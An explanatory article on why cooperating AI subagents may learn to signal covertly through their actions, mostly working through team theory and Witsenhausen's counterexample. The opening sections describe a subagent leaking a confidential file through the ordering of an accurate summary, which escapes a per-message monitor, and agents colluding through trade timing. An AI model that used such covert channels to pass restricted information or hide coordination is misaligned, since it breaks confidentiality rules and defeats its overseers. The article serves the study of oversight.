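# Why cooperating AI subagents may learn to signal covertly through their actions

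## What does it mean to signal through an action?

An agent signals through an action when it chooses the action partly to inform someone else. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists study such signaling chiefly in groups whose members want the same outcome but have seen different things. This matters for AI because many systems are now pipelines in which some agents use the output of others. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each subagent does one part, usually without seeing what the others have seen.

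A company might use two subagents to decide how much to order from a supplier. The first has read a confidential file about the supplier, whose contents it may not pass on, and its job is to summarize the supplier's public annual report. The second sees only the summary and places the order. The summary could open with either revenue or staffing and be equally accurate and complete. Suppose the first subagent opens with revenue when the file is reassuring and with staffing when the file points to trouble, and the second places a large order when the summary opens with revenue and a small one when it opens with staffing. The size of the order then depends on the confidential file, even though every sentence of the summary is true and none mentions the file, so anyone who checked the summary against the public report would find nothing wrong.

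People also signal through their actions constantly, mostly to good effect. A driver waiting to join a busy road edges forward, which gains a metre and shows other drivers that the car is about to pull out. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, list similar cases for self-driving vehicles, which may need to signal that they are about to park, change lanes or drop off a passenger. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a person and a robot carrying a table together. When the person sees that the robot is about to back into an obstacle, they push on the table to steer the robot away instead of speaking.

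The card game bridge is the closest analogy to the pipeline. Partners may not talk about their hands, but when a defender must play either the seven or the two of a suit and neither can win the trick, the defender is free to choose between them. Playing the seven encourages the partner to continue the suit under standard signals, but discourages it under "upside-down" signals. Either system works as long as both partners use the same one. A convention is a shared mapping of this kind between actions and meanings. Without one, the partner can't learn anything useful from the choice of card (or of opening paragraph). Bridge players may agree on their conventions before the game, and their opponents are entitled to ask what a card means.

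### Teams, policies and information structures

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the standard concept for groups of this kind, the team. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak chose the team as a particularly simple form of organization, as a first step toward treating organizations scientifically. Marschak and Radner's 1972 book defines a team, in a passage reproduced by *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), as "an organization the members of which have only common" interests. Teams are hard to run because, as Radner (2018) adds in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, the members control different decisions and may base them on different information. Radner places the theory between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games. A team has only one objective, as a single person does, but its information and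 decisions are divided among its members.

If the members of a team share one objective, they have no reason to deceive each other, and whatever goes wrong comes from what they do not know. Whether subagents built from language models really share one objective is an empirical question. The team is still the right place to start, because it shows how much signaling can arise without any conflict of interest, when every agent is trying only to do the common job well.

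Two more terms describe how a team works. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does; "open with staffing if the file points to trouble" is part of one. The information structure, as Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*, put it, specifies what information each agent has at each time. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give the formal version. Let ω stand for everything uncertain in the outside world, and let the agents act in a fixed order. Agent i receives an observation that may depend on ω and on the actions of the agents before it, and its policy γᵢ turns that observation into an action uᵢ. The team's problem is to choose all the policies together so as to minimize the expected loss

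J(γ) = E[ ℓ(ω, u₁, …, u_N) ].

In the pipeline, ω covers the file and the public report, u₁ is the summary, u₂ is the order, and the second subagent observes only u₁.

Mahajan and colleagues call an information structure static if each agent's observation depends on ω alone, and dynamic if some agents influence what others observe. Signaling, which they define as "communication through control actions", requires a dynamic structure. If the second subagent had read the public report itself and never seen the summary, the structure would have been static, and the summary's wording could not have signaled anything to it.

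A guessing game shows how much a team can gain when teammates observe each other's actions. Olivier Gossner and colleagues solved the game in 2003, and Cuff and Zhao (2011) take it as their starting point in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*. Only Alice knows a long random sequence of zeros and ones in advance. In each round she and Bob both guess the next digit, and they score a point only if both are right. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once Alice has seen the sequence they can communicate only through their guesses. If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob can only toss a coin, and the team averages half a point per round. The best possible average is 0.82. To reach it, Alice has to guess wrong on purpose now and then, in a pattern that lets Bob work out digits still to come but looks like mistakes to an onlooker who doesn't know the strategy.

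Machine-learning researchers mostly use a version of the team problem that unfolds over many steps, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version defined by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step every agent takes an action, and the actions jointly determine the probabilities of the next state and the team's expected reward. Each agent then gets its own observation. A local policy maps one agent's history of observations to its next action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. The best joint policy has the highest expected total reward, but finding it is extremely hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that even with two agents, an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential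 time in the worst case. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that for four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps of history each, the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits.

The basic Dec-POMDP model contains no messages, but agents can still communicate through their actions because, as Amato points out, one agent's action can affect what another observes. A designer can add explicit messages to the lists of actions and observations, and the result is still a Dec-POMDP.

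### Measuring what an action reveals

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals, on average, about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Let X be the state of the confidential file, reassuring or troubling with equal probability, and let Y be the opening of the summary. If the opening always matches the file, only two pairs ever occur, each with probability 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the first subagent tosses a coin to pick the opening, the result is 0. If the opening matches the file nine times out of ten, the result is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten costs nearly half the information.

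The measure also gives a formal condition for the absence of signaling. In *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024) consider two agents who observe A and B and then take actions X and Y. The "no-signaling" condition is I(X;B|A) = 0 and I(Y;A|B) = 0, which means that once you know what an agent observed, the other agent's observation doesn't help you predict its action. Agents that cannot communicate always satisfy this condition, but Dhingra and Kulkarni show that satisfying it does not rule out communication. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and that the two actions agree except when both observations are 1, in which case they differ. Each action on its own can still be a fair coin toss, unrelated to what the other agent saw, so the condition holds and checking each agent separately would miss the pattern.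 Yet the agents cannot produce this pattern using only a random number agreed in advance. They need either a mediator who has seen both observations or a message from one agent to the other.

Positive mutual information does not prove that a subagent is signaling. A subagent that has just read about a supplier's labor troubles may open its summary with staffing merely because the subject is fresh in its context. The opening then reveals something about the file, but that is not why the subagent chose it. The choice becomes a signal, in the sense of an action chosen partly for what it tells another agent, when its effect on the second subagent is part of the reason the first subagent's policy has that pattern. One workable test is to ask whether the pattern would survive if the second subagent could no longer see the opening and the team settled on its best policies again.

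### Two senses of "implicit"

Implicit communication is communication through actions or the state of the task, with no channel set aside for messages. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, use "implicit" for two phenomena. An implicit message arises inside the system, so the agents' own choices can change what there is to communicate. With an implicit channel, the system the agents are working on also carries the message.

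The confidential-file pipeline has an implicit channel but not an implicit message, because the file existed before either subagent started and nothing they do can alter it. A message is implicit when, for example, one subagent reorganizes a codebase and a second has to grasp the new layout from a quick look. The second needs to learn the layout itself, and the first can make that easier by choosing a simpler one. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 control problem, the founding case of the field, has both an implicit message and an implicit channel. Chen and Gündüz (2026) note in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* that researchers only later came to interpret it as communication.

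Chen and Gündüz study a case in which an explicit message is sent through an implicit channel. A leader and a follower jointly steer a system toward a target that only the leader knows, and both can see exactly where the system is at every step. The follower knows how the system behaves and what its own input was, so it can subtract the effects of both from the movement it sees, leaving the leader's input plus random noise. The leader therefore adds an extra term to its steering that encodes the target, and the follower's error in estimating the target shrinks toward zero. For steering alone, the extra term is a disturbance. Grover and Sahai describe this as a dual role, in which the same action has to control the system well now and also communicate, presumably so that control improves later.

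### Open, implicit, covert and collusive

An older way to distinguish explicit from implicit communication is by intent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on learning agents, cites a definition of implicit communication as behavior that unintentionally reveals information, and objects that such definitions are anthropomorphic. This is a good objection for software, where intent is hard to establish. Chen and Gunduz define the terms by the channel's purpose. An explicit channel exists solely for communication, while an implicit channel has some other primary function and carries information as a by-product. An engineer can tell which kind a channel is from the system's design, without having to determine what any agent intended.

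An open message travels over an open channel, a link provided for messages between agents that the overseer knows about and can read. If the first subagent wrote "the file is worrying, order less" in the pipeline's shared log, it would break the confidentiality rule, but anyone reading the log could see the violation. Implicit communication doesn't use such a link. It doesn't have to be secret, though. A driver who edges forward at a junction wants everyone there to understand the signal.

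A signal is covert to a particular observer if that observer cannot read it from what they see, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The choice of opening is covert to a monitor (a person or program that inspects the agents' messages or actions for unwanted behavior) that sees only one summary. An auditor with a hundred summaries and the matching confidential files might spot the pattern within minutes. Opponents at the bridge table can read the seven once they have asked what it means.

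Agents collude against an overseer when they work together toward something the overseer would forbid and hide it from the overseer. Cuff and Zhao describe two high-speed trading systems that work together to shift market prices but risk discovery if they use standard communication channels. They ask how much the systems could communicate through the timing of their trades without hurting their profits. Such signaling would be implicit, covert and collusive, but these properties don't always occur together. Agents can also collude through plain messages that nobody reads, or without any messages, by following a plan they agreed on beforehand.

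The two subagents in the ordering pipeline share the company's goal, an order of the right size, so they are not colluding. They still break the confidentiality rule, because the confidential file helps them get the order right and their shared objective rewards a good order but does not penalize using the file.

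## How can an optimal policy turn an action into a message?

In the ordering pipeline, opening with staffing meant "trouble" because that convention was built into the example. A code can also arise without a built-in convention, as in Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, where two controllers share a numerical task that includes no messages and the policies that do the task well contain a code. The problem is small enough to work through with a pocket calculator.

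### Two controllers and one number

A system starts in a state x₀, a number that comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The controllers try to bring the state to zero, and each of them acts once:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first controller sees x₀ exactly and chooses u₁. The second sees only y, a blurred reading of where the first controller left the state, and chooses u₂. The noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Together they want the lowest expected value of

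k²u₁² + x₂².

The term k²u₁² penalizes effort, and x₂² penalizes error, meaning whatever is left of the state at the end. Only the well-informed controller is therefore penalized for moving. In an analogous pipeline, one subagent would know a file perfectly but be penalized for every edit, and a second would then edit without penalty but see only a noisy version of the file.

The problem is difficult only because the second controller doesn't know x₀. If it did, the first controller could do nothing and the second could subtract x₀, and the team would finish at no cost. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that longer chains of controllers can also finish at no cost if each one knows everything its predecessors knew.

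Engineers had good reason to expect linear policies, which multiply the observation by a constant, to be best here. The equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed. Under those three conditions, a linear policy is optimal for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen, and for some kinds of team.

Linear policies also support each other. Suppose the first controller keeps a fixed fraction t of the state, so that x₁ = t·x₀. Then x₁ and y are jointly normal, the best estimate of x₁ from y is a multiple of y, and the second controller's best reply is linear. Now suppose the second controller uses u₂ = b·y. For each x₀ the first controller then has to minimize

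k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − b)²x₁² + b².

This is a quadratic in x₁ whose minimum lies at a fixed fraction of x₀, so the first controller's best reply is also linear. Once both controllers use the best linear pair of policies, any improvement requires changing both together.

### The best linear cost

Researchers usually test the problem at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. With these values k²σ² = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the first controller keeps a fraction t of the state, its effort costs 0.04 × 25 × (1 − t)², or just (1 − t)². The variance of x₁ is 25t², and the best estimate of a normal variable with variance v through unit noise has a mean squared error of v/(v + 1). The total is

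J(t) = (1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1) = (1 − t)² + t²/(t² + 0.04).

Doing nothing (t = 1) costs 25/26, or about 0.9615. Cancelling the state outright (t = 0) costs 1. To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero, which gives an equation that Zhu and Başar factorize:

(t² − t + 0.04)(t³ + 0.04t − 0.04) = 0.

The quadratic factor has the roots t ≈ 0.958 and t ≈ 0.042. At either root t² + 0.04 equals t, so the cost of error is t²/t = t, and the total is (1 − t)² + t = 1 − t + t² = 0.96. Both roots are global minima. The cubic factor has one real root, t ≈ 0.303, where the cost peaks at about 1.18. A linear controller should therefore make either almost no correction or an almost complete one, because any correction between the two minima costs more.

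The best linear policy improves on doing nothing by only 0.16 percent. A linear policy can only stretch or shrink the whole range of states. The second controller's error stays close to 1, the variance of the noise, unless the range becomes narrow compared with the noise. Shrinking the range that far takes nearly as much control effort as setting every state to zero.

### Rounding the state to two values

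Witsenhausen's alternative was to move the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The distance moved is the gap between |x₀| and 5, and its mean square is

E[x₀²] − 10·E|x₀| + 25 = 25 − 10 × 5√(2/π) + 25 = 50(1 − √(2/π)).

Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives an effort cost of 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.404.

The second controller now knows that the state is either +5 or −5, so it can subtract 5 when y is positive and add 5 when y is negative. It guesses wrong only when the noise is large enough to flip the sign of y, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. A wrong guess leaves the state 10 away from zero and adds 100 to the cost, so errors add about 0.00003 on average. Making a smaller correction when y is close to zero cuts this to 0.00002. The total cost is about 0.4043, well under half that of the best linear policy.

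Two well-separated values work as a code in the same way as the distinct symbols engineers use to transmit data. The sender picks a symbol, noise disturbs it, and the receiver chooses the nearest symbol. If the symbols are far apart compared with the noise, the receiver can recover exactly what the sender sent. Under a linear policy, x₁ can take values arbitrarily close together, so even slight noise leaves some doubt about which one the sender chose.

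The message is implicit. The second controller needs to know x₁, not x₀, and the two-point policy restricts x₁ to two values, when it could have been any number. If the first controller does nothing, the mutual information between x₁ and y is ½ log₂ 26, or about 2.35 bits. Under the two-point policy it is only about 1 bit, yet the cost is far lower because one bit is now enough to specify x₁.

The two-point policy is also a convention, and it lowers the cost only if both controllers follow it. When the first controller does nothing and the second replies as well as it can, the cost is 0.96. If only the first controller switches to rounding to ±5, the cost rises to about 1.37, because the second still scales its reading as though any state were possible. If only the second switches to guessing ±5, the cost rises to about 10.9. If both switch, it falls to 0.40.

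Moving positive states to their average, about 3.99, and negative states to −3.99 works better than using ±5. It lowers the effort cost to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The symbols are closer together, so the cost of error rises to 0.0016, and the total is 0.365. Zhu and Başar use a nearby pair, ±4, in a very short proof that linear policies are not optimal. They bound the effort cost by 0.3634 and the cost of error by 0.0108, so the total is below 0.3742, while no linear policy can do better than 0.96. The proof needs only one nonlinear policy that beats the linear minimum, so it doesn't require knowing the best policy.

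### A code that never fails

Normally distributed noise always leaves a tiny chance of confusing two symbols. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) remove this chance by assuming that the noise lies strictly between −a and a. The first controller divides the number line into bins of width 2a and moves the state to the center of its bin. The second controller finds the center nearest to its reading and subtracts that center from the state.

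If the noise is instead spread evenly between −√3 and √3, its variance is again 1, and the bin centers are about 3.46 apart, at 0, 3.46, 6.93 and so on. If x₀ = 7.2, the first controller moves the state by −0.27, to 6.93. The second controller's reading then falls between 5.20 and 8.66. Only the center at 6.93 could have produced it, so the second controller subtracts 6.93 and the final state is exactly zero.

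Every state is within a distance a of the center of its bin, so the total cost is at most k²a². For k = 0.2, that is 0.12. The average is about a third of this, or 0.04, because most states are not at the edge of a bin. The best pair of linear policies still has a cost of 0.96, since the cost of a linear pair depends only on the variances of the state and the noise.

The bound of k²a² holds for every starting state, so the first controller needs no information about how likely each state is. Grover and Sahai also consider an adversary who picks the worst possible state and the worst noise within the limits. A linear first controller must then leave the state alone, because changing an unlimited state by any fixed fraction could take unlimited effort. The second controller must subtract its whole reading for the same reason, which leaves the noise as error and gives a loss of up to a² = 3.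 The rounding policy's loss is at most 3k², which is lower by a factor of 1/k². This factor is 25 at k = 0.2 and grows without limit as k approaches zero.

### Using more than two levels

Rounding to many levels also helps when the noise is normally distributed. Suppose the levels are a distance d apart. A typical state is then equally likely to be anywhere between two levels, so the mean squared distance it moves is about d²/12 and the effort penalty is about k²d²/12. The second controller picks the wrong level when the noise exceeds d/2 in either direction, which usually adds a penalty of d². With d = 7 and k = 0.2, the average penalty is about 0.163 for effort and 0.023 for errors, for a total of 0.186. Wider spacing raises the effort penalty, and narrower spacing causes more errors.

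Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed in 1999 that the advantage over linear policies has no upper limit, and this trade-off also explains why. If k shrinks while σ grows as 1/k, the same calculation as before gives a best linear cost of 1 − k², which approaches 1. With the rounding policy, the chance that the noise exceeds d/2 is at most e^(−d²/8). If the controllers set d² = 16 ln(1/k), that chance is at most k², and the effort and error terms are both on the order of k² ln(1/k). Both approach zero because the spacing needs to grow only slowly to keep errors rare, while the weight on effort falls much faster.

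*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear policy has a cost close to 1. Rounding to levels 9.92 apart reduces the cost to about 0.00089, more than a thousand times lower.

Researchers have competed for decades to find the best policy at the standard values. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) showed through a search in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that evenly spaced flat levels are not quite the best. Their algorithm holds the second controller's policy fixed and finds the best move for each x₀, then holds the first controller's policy fixed and computes the second's best estimate, and repeats. Each step improves the result, but the process can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. To reduce this risk, they began at k = 3, where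 effort is penalized so heavily that the first controller barely moves the state, and then lowered k to 0.2 in stages.

The first controller's policy began to break up into steps when k reached about 0.4 to 0.6. At k = 0.2 it had four steps for positive states, mirrored for negative ones, and its cost was 0.16692462. Kron and colleagues had assumed nothing about the policy's shape except its symmetry and the fine grid of values their computer used. The code emerged from minimizing the cost, even though nobody had asked for a message. Later searches have lowered the cost slightly, but the best known value is still about 0.167.

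Each step in this policy slopes slightly upward, so the first controller leaves a little of the original variation in place. This saves effort and adds very little to the second controller's error. In a rough calculation, if the first controller keeps a fraction s of the state's distance from the level, its effort cost is proportional to k²(1 − s)², while the cost of error rises roughly in proportion to s². The sum is lowest at s = k²/(1 + k²), or about 0.04.

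The table below lists the costs at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The entries for rounding to multiples of 7 are approximate, and the last row is the policy that Kron and colleagues found.

| What the first controller does | Effort | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Keeps 95.8% of the state (linear) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Keeps 4.2% of the state (linear) | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.9600 |
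| Moves the state to ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Moves the state to ±3.99 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Rounds to the nearest multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Uses four sloped steps on each side of zero | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

### How much better could any policy be?

A search can show that a policy is good without proving that no better one exists. To prove that, researchers need a lower bound, which is a cost that no pair of policies can beat. Grover and colleagues obtain one by treating the second controller's estimate of x₁ as an estimate of x₀ as well.

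Let P be the mean square of u₁. The typical distance from x₀ to x₁ is then √P. If the second controller's estimate is close to x₁, it can't be much further than √P from x₀. But information theory limits how well anyone can recover x₀ from a noisy reading, however clever the code. The mean squared error in estimating x₀ is at least

κ = σ² / ((σ + √P)² + 1).

The typical distance between x₁ and the estimate must therefore be at least √κ − √P. The total cost is then at least k²P + (√κ − √P)², where the second term counts as zero if √P exceeds √κ. Minimizing this over P gives a lower bound of about 0.028 at the standard values. The best known policy has a total cost six times this bound.

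The bound gets much weaker when k is very small and σ very large, because it ignores the rare, unusually large noise that a code with well-separated levels has to guard against. Grover and colleagues derive a sharper bound that accounts for this noise. They compare it with the best of three simple options: doing nothing, cancelling the state, or rounding it to evenly spaced levels. In their numerical calculations, the best option is always within a factor of eight of the bound, whatever the values of k and σ. In the example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the factor is below three.

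So a team can get within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost without knowing the optimal policy, although a factor of eight is loose by engineering standards. The result also means that no other kind of policy can be vastly better than rounding. Linear policies have no such guarantee, because the cost of even the best one can be arbitrarily many times the optimum.

The guarantees are tighter when the controllers handle a long list of independent states at once, each with its own noise. The first controller rounds the whole list to a point in a high-dimensional grid. A longer list makes coding more efficient, because the total amount of noise becomes predictable and the grid points can sit closer together without being mistaken for one another. Even with two states, a hexagonal grid does better than a square one. Grover and colleagues report that, as the list grows without limit,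 rounding alone comes within a factor of 4.45 of the optimum. Combining linear policies with dirty-paper coding, a technique for sending a message past interference that the sender knows in advance, lowers the factor to 2. A better lower bound later reduced it to 1.3. The sloped steps of the single-state problem are a simple form of dirty-paper coding.

More recent work on this version varies what each controller knows and when. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) cites two papers co-authored by Le Treust. In one, from 2024, the second controller can wait for all its readings before it estimates any of the states. In the other, from 2025, the first controller is "causal", meaning it must act on each state before it sees the next. That paper describes a strategy that brings the second controller's estimation cost to zero. A causal controller is closer to a subagent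 that must produce output as work arrives.

### What is known about the exact optimum

The problem now has an exact solution for part of the range of k and σ. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) prove that each σ has a critical value of k. When k is at or above that value, the best pair of policies is linear and essentially unique, and when k is below it, every optimal first policy is nonlinear. The critical value is zero when σ is ½ or less, so linear policies are always best there, and it rises toward 2 as σ grows. In the standard case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, which is far below the critical value of about 1.98 given by their formula, so every optimal first policy is nonlinear.

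The critical value of k is surprisingly high. At k = 1.5, moving the state by one unit is penalized more than twice as heavily as leaving it one unit off at the end, yet the best policy for σ = 5 is still not linear. The proof uses rare, extreme states. Lu and Li take a policy that is approximately linear far from zero and compare it with one in which the first controller sends every state beyond a huge threshold T to a single point between T and 2T. At that distance the noise is negligible and almost no other states produce similar readings, so the second controller can tell where the state is and remove it. Below the critical k, this change always lowers the total penalty if T is large enough.

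The gains from such rare events can be tiny. Lu and Li searched numerically for policies better than the best linear one. They found one at only 39 of the 106 combinations of k and σ they tried below the boundary, and at none of the 86 on or above it. A team just below the boundary has a reason to signal in principle, but it might never notice the difference in its results.

The exact optimum below the boundary is still unknown, but Lu and Li prove that an optimal first policy there is never "tame", which means no ordinary formula can describe it. Tame functions include anything made from finitely many pieces that combine polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, but not, for example, a sine wave that goes on forever. As x₀ grows, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps moving back and forth between two different limits. With steps of constant width, the ratio would approach 1, so the irregularities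 in the optimal policy must keep growing in proportion to the state.

The four-step policy therefore can't be exactly optimal, and neither can any other policy with a finite description of this kind. The cost of such a policy might still be extremely close to the minimum, since the theorem concerns the exact shape of the optimum and doesn't limit how close an approximation can get. In November 2026, Zhu and Başar still describe the general two-stage problem as having no known closed-form solution. Its minimum cost at k = 0.2 and σ = 5 is below 0.167, but nobody has calculated it exactly.

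Another approach is to solve equations that any optimal pair of policies must satisfy. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) use two linked integral equations to express the requirement that each policy be the best reply to the other, and they solve the equations numerically. A pair can meet this requirement without being optimal, as the two linear solutions with a cost of 0.96 do.

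### Longer chains

A pipeline often has more than two stages, and a controller in the middle must read its predecessor's signal and send its own with the same action. Zhu and Başar study chains in which the first controller sees the state exactly, each later one sees only a noisy reading of what its predecessor left, and every controller except the last is penalized for its effort. They restrict all but the last controller to linear policies. This makes the calculation manageable but excludes rounding, so the costs they find are upper bounds on the lowest cost a team could achieve.

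For three controllers, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5 as before, they find three locally best ways to divide the work. In the first, the first controller removes nearly all of the state. In the second, the first two controllers do almost nothing and leave almost all the work to the last. Both have a cost of 0.958. The third is a relay, in which the first controller removes about half of the state and the middle one subtracts three quarters of its reading. The relay's cost is about 0.901, 6.3 percent less than leaving everything to the last controller. With two controllers, the best linear policy saved only 0.16 percent.

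The relay is the best arrangement only while the variance of the initial state is between about 21.9 and 28.2, and the best policies change abruptly at either limit. The relay also stops being best if the objective includes a small penalty on the size of the state after the first controller has acted. A weight of about 0.011, roughly one hundredth of the weight on the final error, is enough.

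## Which teams have a reason to signal?

In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller encodes the state because the code saves the team more than it costs. A team has a reason of this kind only if four conditions hold:

1. An upstream agent knows something that a downstream agent lacks.
2. The upstream agent's action affects what the downstream agent sees.
3. The missing knowledge would improve the downstream agent's decision.
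4. The improvement is worth more than the signal costs the task.

The signaling incentive is the improvement from signaling minus what the team gives up to signal. A small game shows how large this incentive is and what happens when one of the conditions fails.

### A game with four summaries

Suppose the confidential file in the ordering pipeline puts the supplier in one of four risk categories, all equally likely. The first subagent reads the category and writes its summary in one of four forms, which differ only in what comes first. The second subagent sees the summary and names the category, and the team gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. One form suits the summary's other readers best, and using any of the other three reduces the team's reward by c.

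If the first subagent always uses the preferred form, the second can only guess, and the team's average reward is 1/4. If the two assign one form to each category, the second is always right, but the first has to abandon the preferred form three times out of four, losing c each time. The average reward is then 1 − 3c/4. Signaling therefore raises the average reward whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.2, it rises from 0.25 to 0.85.

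The team could also use a smaller code. With m forms in use, it gives m − 1 categories a form of their own and writes up all the rest in the preferred form. Its payoff is

1/4 + (m − 1)(1 − c)/4.

If the other forms all carry the same penalty, each one adds the same amount to what the team earns, so the team should use either all four forms or only the preferred one. If the penalties differ, it should use the preferred form and every other form with a penalty below 1. With penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the best code uses the preferred form and the first two others, and the team earns 0.60.

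If some categories are more likely than others, the threshold of 1 stays the same but the incentive shrinks. Suppose one category has a probability of 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each. The second subagent is right 97 percent of the time without help, so a full code adds only 0.03 × (1 − c).

### Removing one condition at a time

If the second subagent has read the file too, it earns the full payoff without a signal, and any departure from the preferred form is a pure loss. In many cases it will know the answer only some of the time. Suppose it independently learns the category with probability p, and the first subagent can't tell whether this has happened. Without signaling the team earns p + (1 − p)/4. With signaling it earns 1 − 3c/4 as before, because the first subagent has to send the signal every time. The net gain is

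(3/4)(1 − p − c),

so the threshold falls from 1 to 1 − p.

The threshold falls because the first subagent sometimes signals when the second already knows the answer. If the first could see when the second was uninformed, it would signal only then. The net gain would be (3/4)(1 − p)(1 − c), and the threshold would return to 1. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.3, signaling loses 0.075 on average if the first subagent is unsure what the second knows, and gains 0.105 if it can tell. Now suppose the second subagent always knows which two of the four categories are possible, and the first knows this. A code with two forms then supplies the missing information for a net gain of (1 − c)/2, so the threshold is again 1.

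The second condition no longer holds if a program extracts the same table of figures from the summary, whatever its form, and shows the second subagent only that table. The first subagent can still vary the form, but the second has to guess, and the team loses 3c/4.

The third condition fails if the category makes no difference to what the second subagent should do. It can also be only partly met. If the second subagent can decline to name a category and earn a guaranteed 0.5, it declines every time when there is no signaling. A full code then raises the payoff by only 0.5, before subtracting any payoff lost by signaling, and the threshold drops to 2/3. As the guaranteed payoff approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero.

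The fourth condition fails when c is above 1. In language tasks, though, c may often be close to zero, because a writer can usually choose among several openings, orderings or phrasings that serve the reader equally well. When c is zero, any improvement in the second subagent's decision makes signaling worthwhile.

### Static teams

Control theorists have proved more general theorems about which teams have a reason to signal, each covering a particular class of models. In the simplest class, static teams, signaling is impossible because no agent's action affects what another observes. This holds for both discrete and continuous choices.

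Finding the best policies is harder. Radner solved the problem for one class of static teams in 1962, in a paper first circulated as Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955). He assumed that the uncertain quantities are jointly normal, that each agent observes a linear combination of them, and that the team minimizes a quadratic function of its actions with a single lowest point. He proved that such a team has exactly one best joint policy, which is linear.

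Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, give a short proof that linear policies can be optimal in a static team. When one agent changes its policy, the others still observe what they did before. The expected cost is therefore a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the joint policy. It has no second low point, so if each agent's policy is the best reply to the others, the team has reached the optimum. Linear policies can meet this condition because, when the variables are normally distributed, an agent's best estimate of a teammate's observation is a multiple of its own.

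For example, let x have variance 1, and let two agents each see x plus independent noise of variance 1. They choose u₁ and u₂ to minimize the expected value of

(x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

The first agent's best choice satisfies 2u₁ = E[x | y₁] − E[u₂ | y₁], where y₁ is its reading. If each agent multiplies its reading by a, this becomes 2a = 1/2 − a/2, so a = 0.2. Each agent corrects less than it would alone because it expects the other to correct too. The linear policies in Witsenhausen's problem are also best replies to each other, but there the first controller's policy changes what the second one sees, so the cost is no longer convex.

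Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, show that a team's problem is convex if the cost is convex on average, given everything the agents jointly observe, even if it isn't convex in every situation. In one of their examples, the cost is not convex in a tenth of cases. The agents cannot tell these cases from a much larger group in which it is convex, so the team's problem is still convex.

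Linearity does not carry over to discrete choices, because an agent picking one of four summaries cannot pick "0.2 times the reading." A discrete team can be hard to optimize even without signaling. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general static problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### When the downstream agent knows what the upstream agent knew

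In a pipeline, agents do affect what others see. For such teams, Ho and Chu propose the partially nested information structure. It requires that if agent j's action affects what agent i observes, directly or through a chain of other agents, then agent i also knows everything agent j knew when j acted.

Suppose the first agent sees x and adds u₁ to it. The second sees both x and a noisy reading of the result, y = x + u₁ + noise. They agreed on their policies in advance, so the second can feed x into the first agent's policy, compute u₁ and subtract it from y. This leaves x + noise, whatever the first agent's policy was. The second agent therefore learns nothing from the action that it couldn't have worked out for itself. Ho and Chu apply this argument to one agent after another to convert the whole team into an equivalent static one.

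They point out that this conversion works for any cost function. It also doesn't need linear equations or normal distributions, as long as each agent can reverse the effect of earlier actions on its observations. The agents must use deterministic policies, because an agent can't compute a teammate's action if that action depends on private randomness. This restriction doesn't worsen the team's best performance, since Yüksel and Saldi prove that private randomness never improves it. If the cost is quadratic and the observations are linear and normal, Radner's theorem applies to the static version, so the best policies are unique and linear.

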